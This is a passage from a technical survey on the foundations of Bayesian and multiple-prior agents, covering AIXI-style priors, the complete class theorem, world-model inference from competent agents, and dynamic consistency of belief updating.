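The strictly rational agent stays. Both environments give a reward of 0 in the first state, so the agent never sees anything that would change its weights, and it stays forever even if the environment is good. It would explore only if its weight on the good environment were above 0.66. This prior dominates the truth but isn't optimistic, because the best achievable value under it is 0, while the true best value is 3.12.

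An optimist that treats the two environments as separate possibilities walks to the end straight away. Sunehag and Hutter also describe making the single-prior agent explore by adding a third environment whose last state has a very high reward. If the third environment has a weight of 0.02 and the other two share the rest equally, a reward of 12 in its last state is enough at a discount of 0.9.

Whether the optimist does better depends on what we count. By the agent's own discounted standard, staying is better, because exploring could lose 6.13, about twice the 3.12 that the cautious agent might miss, and with equal weights it loses 1.50 on average. The guarantees concern what happens late in the run, to which a discount of 0.9 gives almost no weight. They matter to a designer who cares about a longer period than the agent plans for, the situation for which Sunehag and Hutter propose the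 weaker axioms.

### Ignorance in recent work on universal agents

AIXI's mixture also raises the question of several priors, because it includes programs that may stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore sum to less than one. If there are two possible observations, for example, the first might have probability 0.5 and the second 0.3. The usual interpretation treats the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance, so that the first observation has a probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. They then value a policy with the *Choquet integral*, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility over all ways of distributing the missing probability.

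If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give the same values, since the worst continuation is to earn nothing forever. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action ends the interaction with probability one half and earns 2 if it doesn't. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. If the end means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action, which is worth 1. If the end means that the agent doesn't know what follows, it assumes the worst, which is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since no lower reward exists. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that viewing the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

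*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) combines caution with optimism. Its hypotheses describe the environment only partly. For each action, a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe, and an adversary may choose a different member of the set every round. One example is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of distributions.

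Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel at the door, which succeeds 40 percent of the time, or hand it over. Handing it over succeeds with a probability that may vary from day to day, between 0.6 and 0.9 if the neighbours are helpful and between 0.2 and 0.5 if they are busy. A robot that considers only the worst case across both possibilities leaves every parcel at the door, because 0.2 is less than 0.4, and never learns whether the neighbours are helpful. A robot that considers only the best case keeps handing parcels over even after learning that the neighbours are busy, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and it may succeed only 20 percent of the time.

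The robot does better if it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and cautious within each one. It then hands over parcels, because this guarantees 0.6 if the neighbours are helpful, and switches to the door if its success rate stays clearly below 0.6. Appel and Kosoy measure *regret* against the same standard, the best guaranteed reward for an agent that knows the right hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. They prove upper and lower bounds on regret for general classes of hypotheses, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

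Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a special case in which linear equations relate actions to average outcomes. Over $T$ rounds, its total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the average regret per round to about a tenth. In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action, and picks the action with the best worst case. The learner is optimistic because the set starts out too small, which makes the worst cases look too good. Whenever the average over a block of rounds falls outside the set, the learner enlarges it. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of the special case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely to exist.

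A designer can also put weights on the hypotheses and consider the worst case only within each one. With a weight of 0.6 on helpful neighbours, handing over the parcel is worth $0.6 \cdot 0.6 + 0.4 \cdot 0.2 = 0.44$, so the robot tries it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements agents that can combine weights and worst cases in this way. In the paper's small test problems, which have no changing state, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. When every hypothesis specifies exact probabilities, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

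## Weights derived from undominated policies

The strict axioms require an agent to answer bets that no choice of policy could offer it. Another argument for weights uses only the available policies. It assumes that an agent shouldn't follow a policy if another available policy *dominates* it, which means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For example, a cleaning robot that photographs the landing on all ten steps earns (0, 0, 0) in the three houses. Stay earns (20, 20, 20), so it dominates this policy. A policy that no other dominates is *undominated*. Economists call it Pareto optimal, and statisticians call it admissible.

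### A coin flip between two policies

Suppose there are two environments and three policies, with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two policies dominates the third, because each earns nothing in one environment. But the agent can toss a fair coin before its first step, then follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails. In either environment, this earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its value vector is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4).

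The third policy is also not optimal under any weights. If the first environment has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the three policies are worth $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4, and either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5.

A designer with two robots in the same unknown environment doesn't need the coin. Together the robots earn exactly 1 if one follows the first policy and the other follows the second, but 0.8 if both follow the third.

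The argument assumes, as Sunehag and Hutter do, that rewards already measure utility. If the entries measured grams of dust instead, the designer who values dust at its square root would still prefer a certain 0.4 grams to an even chance of 1 gram or none. The argument also assumes that the agent can randomise. If it can't, it may follow the third policy even though no weights make that policy optimal, because no available policy dominates it.

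### The complete class theorem

The example is a case of a general theorem. If there are finitely many environments and the agent can randomise, every undominated policy has the highest weighted value for some list of non-negative weights.

Let $V$ be the set of value vectors that the agent can achieve. If two policies have the vectors $x$ and $y$, following the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise gives $qx + (1-q)y$. Every point on the line segment between $x$ and $y$ is therefore also in $V$, so $V$ is convex. In the example, $V$ is a triangle with the three policies' vectors at its corners, and its undominated points form the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

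Now let $v$ be the value vector of an undominated policy, and let $Q$ be the set of all vectors that are larger than $v$ in every entry. $Q$ is convex too, and it has no point in common with $V$, because a policy with such a vector would dominate $v$. Minkowski's theorem, which also gave the weights for bets, therefore provides numbers $w_i$, not all zero, and a constant $c$ such that

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \le c \ \text{ for every } x \in V, \qquad \sum_i w_i y_i \ge c \ \text{ for every } y \in Q.$$

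None of the $w_i$ is negative. If one were, we could make the matching entry of $y$ as large as we liked without leaving $Q$, and the weighted sum of $y$ would fall below $c$. Adding a small $\varepsilon > 0$ to every entry of $v$ gives a vector in $Q$, whose weighted sum is at least $c$. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero shows that the weighted sum of $v$ is also at least $c$. No policy has a weighted sum above $c$, so the weighted sum of $v$ is the highest. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one.

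The hyperplane in this proof is a *supporting hyperplane*, which touches $V$ at $v$ and has all of $V$ on one side.

Abraham Wald proved the original version in the 1940s. In his problem, a statistician must choose a rule for turning data into decisions without knowing which state of nature produced the data. A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Wald showed that, under suitable conditions, the rules that minimize average loss for some prior form a complete class. For an agent with finitely many environments and finitely many deterministic policies, this means that every policy that isn't optimal under any choice of weights is dominated by one that is optimal under some choice.

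### One choice, many weights

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's weights are unique. The policy (1, 0) has the highest value for any $w$ of at least one half, and (0, 1) for any $w$ of at most one half. Only the policies that mix the two determine the weight, which must be one half. Geometrically, many lines can touch a triangle at a corner, but only one runs along a given edge.

The cleaning robot's choices are just as uninformative. Let $p_1$ be its weight on the dusty landing and $p_3$ its weight on the open stairwell. Among Stay, Try and Look, it will choose Look whenever

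$$p_1 > \tfrac{1}{9} \quad \text{and} \quad p_3 > \frac{1 + 3p_1}{19}.$$

With a weight of one third on the dusty landing, for instance, any weight above about 0.11 on the stairwell is enough.

An agent that judges policies by their worst case can also satisfy the theorem. In the coin example, it tosses the coin and guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, as an agent with equal weights might do. Now suppose the first policy earns 2 instead of 1 in the first environment. The worst-case agent follows it with probability 1/3 and the second policy with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected reward of 2/3. An averaging agent would be willing to mix these two policies only if $2w = 1 - w$, or $w = 1/3$. The weight on the first environment has changed from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent has learned nothing about which environment is real. This change violates the strict axioms, but a dominance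 argument applied to each decision separately doesn't rule it out.

A dominance test can detect the change if the agent makes both decisions in the same environment and adds up the rewards. If the worst-case agent makes each decision separately, it gets $(1/2, 1/2) + (2/3, 2/3)$, or about (1.17, 1.17). It could instead follow the second policy for certain in the first problem, which earns (0, 1), and the first policy with probability 2/3 in the second problem, which earns (4/3, 1/3). This plan earns (4/3, 4/3) in total, or about (1.33, 1.33), so it dominates the original plan.

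A combined plan for several such decisions has the highest weighted total only if each part has the highest value under the same weights. An agent that avoids dominated combined plans therefore makes all its decisions consistent with one set of weights. But this applies only to decisions the agent will actually face, whereas Sunehag and Hutter's axioms require consistency across every possible bet.

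### Zero weights

The theorem allows some weights to be zero, and an agent with a zero weight may choose a dominated policy. Suppose two policies have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the agent's weights are 1 and 0. Both policies are then worth 1, so the agent may choose the first, although the second dominates it.

Hutter proves that if every weight is strictly positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum is undominated. A policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in one would have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction. The proof also works for infinitely many environments, provided the weighted sums are finite.

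With finitely many environments and deterministic policies, the converse holds: every undominated policy has the highest value for some strictly positive weights. This follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. With infinitely many policies, an undominated policy may have the highest value only when some weight is zero. Suppose an agent sets a dial to an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees and earns $\cos\theta$ in the first environment and $\sin\theta$ in the second. Setting the dial to 0 is undominated because every other setting earns less than 1 in the first environment. But if the weights $w$ and $1-w$ on the two environments are both positive, the best setting satisfies $\tan\theta = (1-w)/w > 0$, so the dial setting of 0 is best only if the second environment has zero weight.

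Hutter also proves balanced Pareto optimality, a stronger property than being undominated. If a rival policy does worse than the agent's policy in some environments, its weighted gains elsewhere can't exceed its weighted losses. For example, suppose the two policies earn different rewards only in two environments, with weights 0.5 and 0.001. A rival that loses 1 in the first can gain up to 500 in the second, but a rival that loses 1 in the second can gain at most 0.002 in the first. Because the property measures gains and losses by the agent's own weights, it can't show that those weights are reasonable.

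### When every policy is undominated

With infinitely many environments, the hyperplane argument still works if the values are bounded, but the weights may be only finitely additive. For example, suppose an agent may press a button once, at any step. In environment $k$, pressing at step $k$ or later gains 1, and pressing earlier loses 1. Never pressing earns 0 in every environment. No policy dominates never pressing, because any policy that might press the button has a negative expected reward in environment $k$ for all large enough $k$.

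No countably additive prior makes never pressing optimal. Under any such prior, the first $n$ environments on the list have more than half the weight for some finite $n$, so pressing at step $n$ has a positive expected reward. However, an agent that values bets by their long-run average assigns a value of −1 to pressing at any given step, so it never presses.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is undominated in the class of all computable environments. The dominance argument therefore rules out no policies for a designer who wants one agent for all of those environments.

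To see how this can happen, add a third environment to the coin example, in which only the third policy earns anything:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin flip no longer dominates the third policy, and the third policy is now also best under some weights. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, it is worth 0.7, and the others are worth 0.25 each.

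Leike and Hutter show that the class of all computable environments always contains such an environment, which they call a buddy environment. If some policy $\pi'$ dominated $\pi$, the two would have to earn different values in some environment, so they must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Let $k$ be the step at which they first differ on the shortest such history. The buddy environment produces the observations and rewards of this history for the first $k-1$ steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step $k$ is the one $\pi$ would take, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0 forever.

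The two policies earn the same rewards before step $k$, but from step $k$ onward $\pi$ earns every reward and $\pi'$ earns none. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a first difference at step 5, this puts $\pi$ ahead by $0.9^4/(1-0.9) \approx 6.56$. So $\pi'$ doesn't dominate $\pi$. The same construction works for randomised policies if the environment rewards an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than $\pi'$ does.

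A program for this environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't. Leike and Hutter point out that the environment needs only finitely many internal states, so removing more complicated environments from the class wouldn't help. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) counts this among the results that undermine all the optimality properties previously proved for AIXI.

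The construction works because one environment in a policy's favour, however contrived, is enough to make the policy undominated. A designer can avoid this by considering only a few environments, such as the three houses, or by giving contrived environments little weight. But both options require an opinion about which environments matter, which the dominance argument doesn't supply.

### Inferring a model from competence

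A third way to derive probabilities starts from what an agent can achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently competent agent different goals and see how it responds can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't randomise. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must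 be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate inferred from the agent's choices. For $n > 1$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.105 of the truth at depth 51 and within about 0.033 at depth 501.

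The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box with probability 0.3. We ask the robot either to light a green lamp and then succeed at most $r$ times in ten attempts, or to light a red lamp and then succeed more than $r$ times. The robot can't control how often the gripper succeeds, so its choice of lamp is a bet on the number of successes. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so an optimal robot lights the red lamp when $r = 2$. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so it lights the green lamp when $r = 3$. From this switch, we can infer that the gripper's success probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. A robot that isn't quite optimal might switch at a different $r$, which makes the estimate less precise.

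This resembles finding an agent's probability by offering it a ticket at different prices. Here the robot only succeeds or fails, so we vary the threshold $r$ instead of the price. More attempts allow finer thresholds, so deeper goals give better estimates.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices on one-step goals alone give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Like Sunehag and Hutter's pizza customer, an agent with such goals only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state.

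### How much competence does the theorem need?

The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at every goal up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only $n$ simple either-or goals. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents that didn't meet this assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

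In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version that requires only good average performance and allows the agent to randomise. He explicitly treats the either-or goals as bets. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, an agent whose success rate is 5 percent below the best possible chooses the less likely side less than 9 percent of the time. If the two sides have nearly equal chances, choosing the less likely one barely lowers the success rate, so good performance is little evidence of what the agent knows.

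*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picks a lamp by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half the best success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. For deterministic agents, the paper shows that goals offering only two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

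His result also covers agents that can't see the true state, but only if the goals refer to that state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the environment's hidden workings. If every state looks the same, it can be optimal without knowing anything about them.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and isn't optimal, then for any $\delta$ below 1 it falls short by more than $\delta$ on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore estimate each transition separately, using only goals that depend on it. For $P = 0.5$, $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, their error bound is about 0.025, compared with 0.104 from the original theorem. However, their algorithm for certifying a transition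 takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can test an agent's knowledge only where the tester already knows that probability.

All these results require the agent to respond to many different goals, much as the betting theorem requires it to respond to many bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead considers an agent that isn't told which task it faces, so any model it has must be in its memory of past events. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) requires a policy to be optimal for only one reward function.

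The probabilities in the world-model theorem also differ in meaning from those in the betting theorem. Sunehag and Hutter's axioms require only consistency, whereas Richens and colleagues measure success in the real environment, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. An agent that has just entered an unknown environment is not yet competent there, so the theorem can't be used to choose its initial weights.

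Richens and colleagues also describe a version closer to the betting theorem. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the environment, the same method recovers that model, even if the model is inaccurate. Unlike Savage's theorem, this version doesn't require the agent to rank all its options, but it does assume that the agent has a model.

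## Updating the weights over time

The four axioms concern the bets an agent would accept at one moment. An agent can change its probability for dry weather from 3/4 on Monday to 1/10 on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, and still satisfy all four axioms on both days. A rule for revising the weights therefore needs a further premise connecting one moment with the next.

### Called-off bets

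In the 2011 axioms paper, Sunehag and Hutter get conditional probabilities from bets on two horse races. Suppose A or B will win the first race and C or D the second. The agent has an answer to every bet on the pair of results, so the theorem gives each pair a probability:

| | C wins second race | D wins second race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins first race | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B wins first race | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

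A bet on the second race gains 1 if C wins and loses 2 if D wins. C and D each have a probability of 0.5, so the bet is worth −0.5 and the agent refuses it. A *called-off* version of the bet has the same payoffs if A wins the first race, and otherwise nothing is gained or lost. This version is worth $0.3 \cdot 1 - 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.1$, so the agent accepts it.

In general, a bet that pays $y_C$ or $y_D$ and is off unless A wins has the value $0.3y_C + 0.1y_D$. Dividing by 0.4, the probability that A wins, changes no decision and turns the coefficients into 0.75 and 0.25. Sunehag and Hutter define the conditional probability of $i$ given $j$ in this way:

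$$\Pr(i \mid j) = \frac{\Pr(i, j)}{\Pr(j)}.$$

Multiplying out gives $\Pr(i \mid j)\Pr(j) = \Pr(j \mid i)\Pr(i)$, which is one form of Bayes' rule.

The division requires A to have a positive probability. If the agent is certain that A will lose, every bet that depends on A winning is worth zero, so its answers depend only on how it breaks ties.

### From valuing bets to acting on news

The agent gives all of these answers before the first race, so they don't determine which bets it will accept after A has won. Before the race, it might value C at 0.75 in bets that are off unless A wins, then give C a probability of 0.5 after seeing A win. Each set of answers satisfies the axioms. Ramsey drew this distinction in "Truth and Probability", noting that learning something might, for psychological reasons, change a person's whole system of opinions.

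In the axioms paper, Sunehag and Hutter define the choices of the "informed" agent, the one that has seen A win, as the choices the original agent makes on called-off bets. Their conclusion that an agent partway through a run maximises expected reward under conditional probabilities depends on this definition.

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter replace the definition with a principle they call time consistency. An agent guesses the next few bits of a sequence, and a table gives its reward for each pair of guess and actual continuation. If the first bit of its guess proves correct and the rewards haven't changed, the agent must keep the rest of its guess.

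Suppose the agent gives the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 the probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A correct guess earns 1 if it starts with 1 and nothing if it starts with 0, so the agent guesses 10. If the first bit is 1, it must still guess 0 for the second. An agent whose probabilities had moved to 0.4 for 10 and 0.6 for 11 would switch to guessing 1, which would violate the principle.

Smaller changes in the ratio can also reverse the agent's preference under other rewards. Suppose the ratio of 10 to 11 moves from 3:2 to 5:4. If a correct 11 earns 1.4 instead of 1, the agent prefers 10 before the update, with an expected reward of 0.3 against 0.28, and 11 after it, with about 0.62 against 0.56. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that sequences the observation doesn't contradict must keep their probability ratios. Here 10 and 11 stay at 3:2, so their new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which are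 the conditional probabilities.

Their formal definition is too strong because it covers every possible reward table. Suppose guessing 11 also earns 1 if the sequence is 00. Guessing 11 is then worth $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, and the agent prefers it to 10, which is worth 0.3. Once the first bit is 1, the agent can no longer earn that extra reward, so an agent that conditions on the observation switches to 10. This switch violates the definition, although it is not inconsistent. We can repair the definition by applying the principle only when all guesses that fit the observation earn the same in the outcomes that the observation rules out. Called-off bets meet this condition because they pay nothing in those outcomes. The repaired principle still determines the ratios, since both tables in the previous two paragraphs also meet the condition.

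Sunehag and Hutter apply the same principle to environments and derive AIXI's learning rule. The agent discards the environments that its history contradicts and keeps the ratios between the weights of the rest. If the cleaning robot has weights of 0.5 on the dusty landing, 0.45 on thin dust and 0.05 on the open stairwell, and it learns only that the stairwell is closed, the first two weights become about 0.53 and 0.47.

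When environments involve chance, an observation can favour one environment without contradicting another. Suppose a machine pays out with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The pair "good and pays" then has probability 0.45, and "bad and pays" has 0.15. A payout contradicts only the pairs in which the machine doesn't pay. The surviving pairs keep their ratio of 3:1, so the machine is now good with probability 0.75. In general, the weight on environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is

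$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h \mid \pi)}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(h \mid \pi)}.$$

This formula can never raise a weight of zero, so an agent that thinks of a new environment halfway through its run and starts to take it seriously is not conditioning. Some of the optimistic agents in Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper deliberately do this by adding environments to a finite list as they run.

### A sure loss across time

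Sunehag and Hutter assume time consistency and say little in its defence beyond noting that an agent without it could change its mind about its initial beliefs. The best-known argument for conditioning is that failing to condition costs an agent money. The philosopher David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Return to the agent that values C at 0.75 given that A wins, but will move to 0.5 once A has won. A bookmaker who knows this offers three trades, each fair by the agent's probabilities at the time:

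- Before the first race, the agent pays 75 for a ticket that pays 100 if C wins, with a full refund if A loses.
- Also before the first race, it pays 10 for a ticket that pays 25 if A wins.
- If A wins, it sells the first ticket back for 50.

If A wins, the agent loses 25 on the first ticket and gains 15 on the second. If A loses, it gets its 75 back and loses the 10. Either way, it loses 10 overall. If its probability were going to rise above 0.75 instead, the bookmaker could take the other side of each trade.

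An agent that updates by conditioning avoids this sure loss. It accepts a later trade only if the trade has non-negative expected value under its conditional probabilities. Viewed from the start, that trade is a bet that is called off if the agent doesn't receive the relevant evidence, and it also has non-negative expected value under the original probabilities. The same is therefore true of all the trades together, so they cannot lose money in every outcome.

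The argument applies only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will respond to A's victory. If the agent follows no fixed rule, the bookmaker can't tell which side of the trades to take.

David Christensen made a more basic objection in 1991. Suppose a wife gives a claim C a probability of 0.75 and her husband gives it 0.5. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays 100 if C is true for 75 and buy the same ticket from him for 50, so the couple loses 25 whatever happens. Nobody concludes that either of them is irrational, because people may disagree. Christensen asked why a person's earlier and later opinions should have to agree when a couple's need not. He also pointed out that the same kind of argument would require us to trust all our future opinions. Someone who expects to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly would have to be confident now that they can fly,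 or face a sure loss.

This is a good reply if conditioning is meant as a requirement of consistent belief, but it matters less to a designer who cares about an agent's total reward. A couple with a joint bank account also has a reason to stop trading through the bookmaker, even if neither spouse's opinion is mistaken. But that reason comes from wanting a high total, which already favours choosing a good policy for the whole run.

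### Planning once and planning again

An agent that chooses a complete policy before its first step and follows it needs no separate rule for updating the weights. For example, the oil prospector's policy Test-first includes a plan for each survey result. An updating rule matters when an agent reconsiders its policy partway through. Sunehag and Hutter treat choosing once and recalculating at every step as equivalent in their theorem on AIXI's convergence.

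To see why, divide the value of a policy $\pi$ into the rewards of the first $t$ steps and everything after them:

$$V^\pi_\xi = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}r_t\right] + \gamma^t \sum_h \xi(h \mid \pi)\, V^\pi_\xi(h).$$

Here $h$ runs over the histories possible after $t$ steps, and $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is the expected reward from then on, with discounting restarted and the weights conditioned on $h$. Suppose that after some history $h$, a different continuation would be better by $d$. The agent could have included that continuation in its original policy, which would have raised the policy's value by $\gamma^t\,\xi(h \mid \pi)\,d$. So if $\pi$ was the best policy at the start, the agent will find no improvement after any history with positive probability. It might still switch, but only to an equally good continuation.

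This argument assumes a single prior, conditioning, and geometric discounting. With a single prior, the probabilities $\xi(h \mid \pi)$ are fixed, so an improvement after one history always counts in the total. With conditioning, the agent measures $d$ after $h$ with the same probabilities it used for that history at the start. Geometric discounting multiplies all the later rewards by the same factor $\gamma^t$, so their relative importance doesn't change.

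If the agent doesn't condition, it may abandon its plan, as the agent that switched from 10 to 11 did. Non-geometric discounting can have the same effect. Suppose an agent divides each reward by the number of days until it arrives, counting today as day one. On day 1, it compares a reward of 2 on day 10, worth 0.2, with a reward of 3 on day 12, worth 0.25, and plans to wait. On day 10, the first is worth 2 and the second 1, so it takes the first. With a geometric discount of 0.9 per day, it would wait on both days, because $3 \cdot 0.9^2 = 2.43$ is more than 2. In the earlier coin-toss example, recalculating the best achievable reward breaks the plan by changing the units.

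### An urn that reverses a preference

With several priors, an agent can abandon its plan even if it discounts geometrically and conditions every prior correctly. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent chooses between a ticket that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow. It judges each ticket by its lowest chance of winning under any of the priors. Before the agent learns the colour, someone will announce whether the ball is yellow.

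| Ticket | Lowest chance at the start | Lowest chance after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

At the start, the second ticket wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, but the first might win on only 30. After the announcement "not yellow", the second ticket wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls, so the agent now prefers the first ticket. If the announcement is "yellow", both tickets win.

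*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) presents the same case as a choice of climate policy. A group of experts agrees that low climate sensitivity has a probability of one third but knows nothing about how the remaining two thirds divides between medium and high. A government that follows the most pessimistic expert may regret its policy once it learns that sensitivity isn't high.

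Someone could exploit an agent that doesn't foresee its own reversal. Suppose a winning ticket pays 90 and the agent starts with the ticket on red or yellow. It will pay 20 to exchange this for the ticket on black or yellow, because its worst case improves from 30 to $60 - 20 = 40$. If it then learns "not yellow", it will pay another 20 to change back, because its worst case improves from 0 to $30 - 20 = 10$. This leaves it 40 poorer than if it had kept its first ticket. If it learns "yellow" instead, it is 20 poorer.

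An optimist reverses in the same way if the tickets lose money instead of winning it. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist recalculates at every step, so the policy it follows over a whole run may be one it would never have chosen.

An agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked doesn't have this problem. In this example, its priors rank the tickets differently both before and after the announcement, so the agent never ranks one above the other. Bastianello and colleagues describe how the conflict arises when the agent resolves such differences by comparing worst cases.

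### Keeping the plan

The simplest reply is to choose a policy at the start and keep to it. The agent takes the ticket on black or yellow and refuses to exchange it after "not yellow". To justify refusing, it must revise its priors in a way that depends on its plan. For instance, it could drop every prior on which black is less likely than red. The lowest probability is then 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) credits Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff with showing that consistency over time requires updating that depends on past choices and on the options that were available.

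Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that such an agent cares about sunk costs. Suppose one ticket wins only on red and another only on black, and the agent can pay a fee to make both win on yellow too. If it doesn't pay, it plans to bet on red, because the worst case is 30, against 0 for black. If it pays, it plans to bet on black, because the worst case is 60, against 30 for red. Once the agent learns "not yellow", the fee has bought nothing and can't be recovered. Yet an agent that keeps its plan still bets on black if it paid the fee and on red if it didn't.

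Alternatively, the agent can accept that it will change its mind and plan around it. It then does better if it never hears the announcement, because it can hold the ticket on black or yellow, whose worst case is 60. The agent knows that if it hears the announcement, it will switch to red after "not yellow", which leaves a worst case of 30. It would therefore pay up to 30 to avoid free information, which could never hurt an agent with one prior. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this absurd too, and conclude that preferring the known odds was a mistake in the first place.

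Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent is paying for commitment, not avoiding information as such. The announcement would do no harm if the agent could commit itself to the ticket on black or yellow, and commitment has value to anyone who expects to choose differently later. In his view, a theory can fully keep any two of three things: freedom in how agents respond to unknown odds, consistency over time, and *consequentialism*, which means that choices depend only on what can still happen. He doesn't think any principle of rationality settles which one to give up.

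Giving up the sure-thing principle leads back towards a single prior. Wang (2003) cites a result of Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that an agent must update by Bayes' rule if it is consistent over time and satisfies all of Savage's other axioms.

### Restricting the set of priors

An agent can also keep several priors and remain consistent, for some sets of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prove that a worst-case agent that ignores what can no longer happen is consistent over time exactly when its set of priors is *rectangular* and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the next observation with any prior's probabilities for what follows, chosen separately for each observation, always gives a prior in the set.

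The urn's priors fail this test. The chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow". A rectangular set must allow both to be 1 at once, which would make every ball red, although the agent knows that only 30 are. With the enlarged set, the lowest chance of winning is 0 for the ticket on black or yellow and 1/3 for the ticket on red or yellow. The agent now prefers red or yellow from the start, so it never reverses its preference, but several priors were meant to explain the opposite preference, for black or yellow.

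Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this and conclude that consistency over time is problematic in some settings. They answer the worry about impossible urns by distinguishing the probabilities an agent thinks possible from the larger set it uses to make decisions. The larger set also reflects the agent's reasoning about its later choices. They consider their model natural when the uncertainty comes one step at a time. In one example, a quantity moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the agent knows only that the chance of moving up lies in some interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, whatever has happened so far.

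The set of priors for a coin with a fixed but unknown bias between 0.4 and 0.6 is not rectangular. To make it rectangular, we have to add coins whose bias changes from toss to toss, such as one that lands heads with probability 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. An agent learning about a fixed environment must therefore also guard against ones that change.

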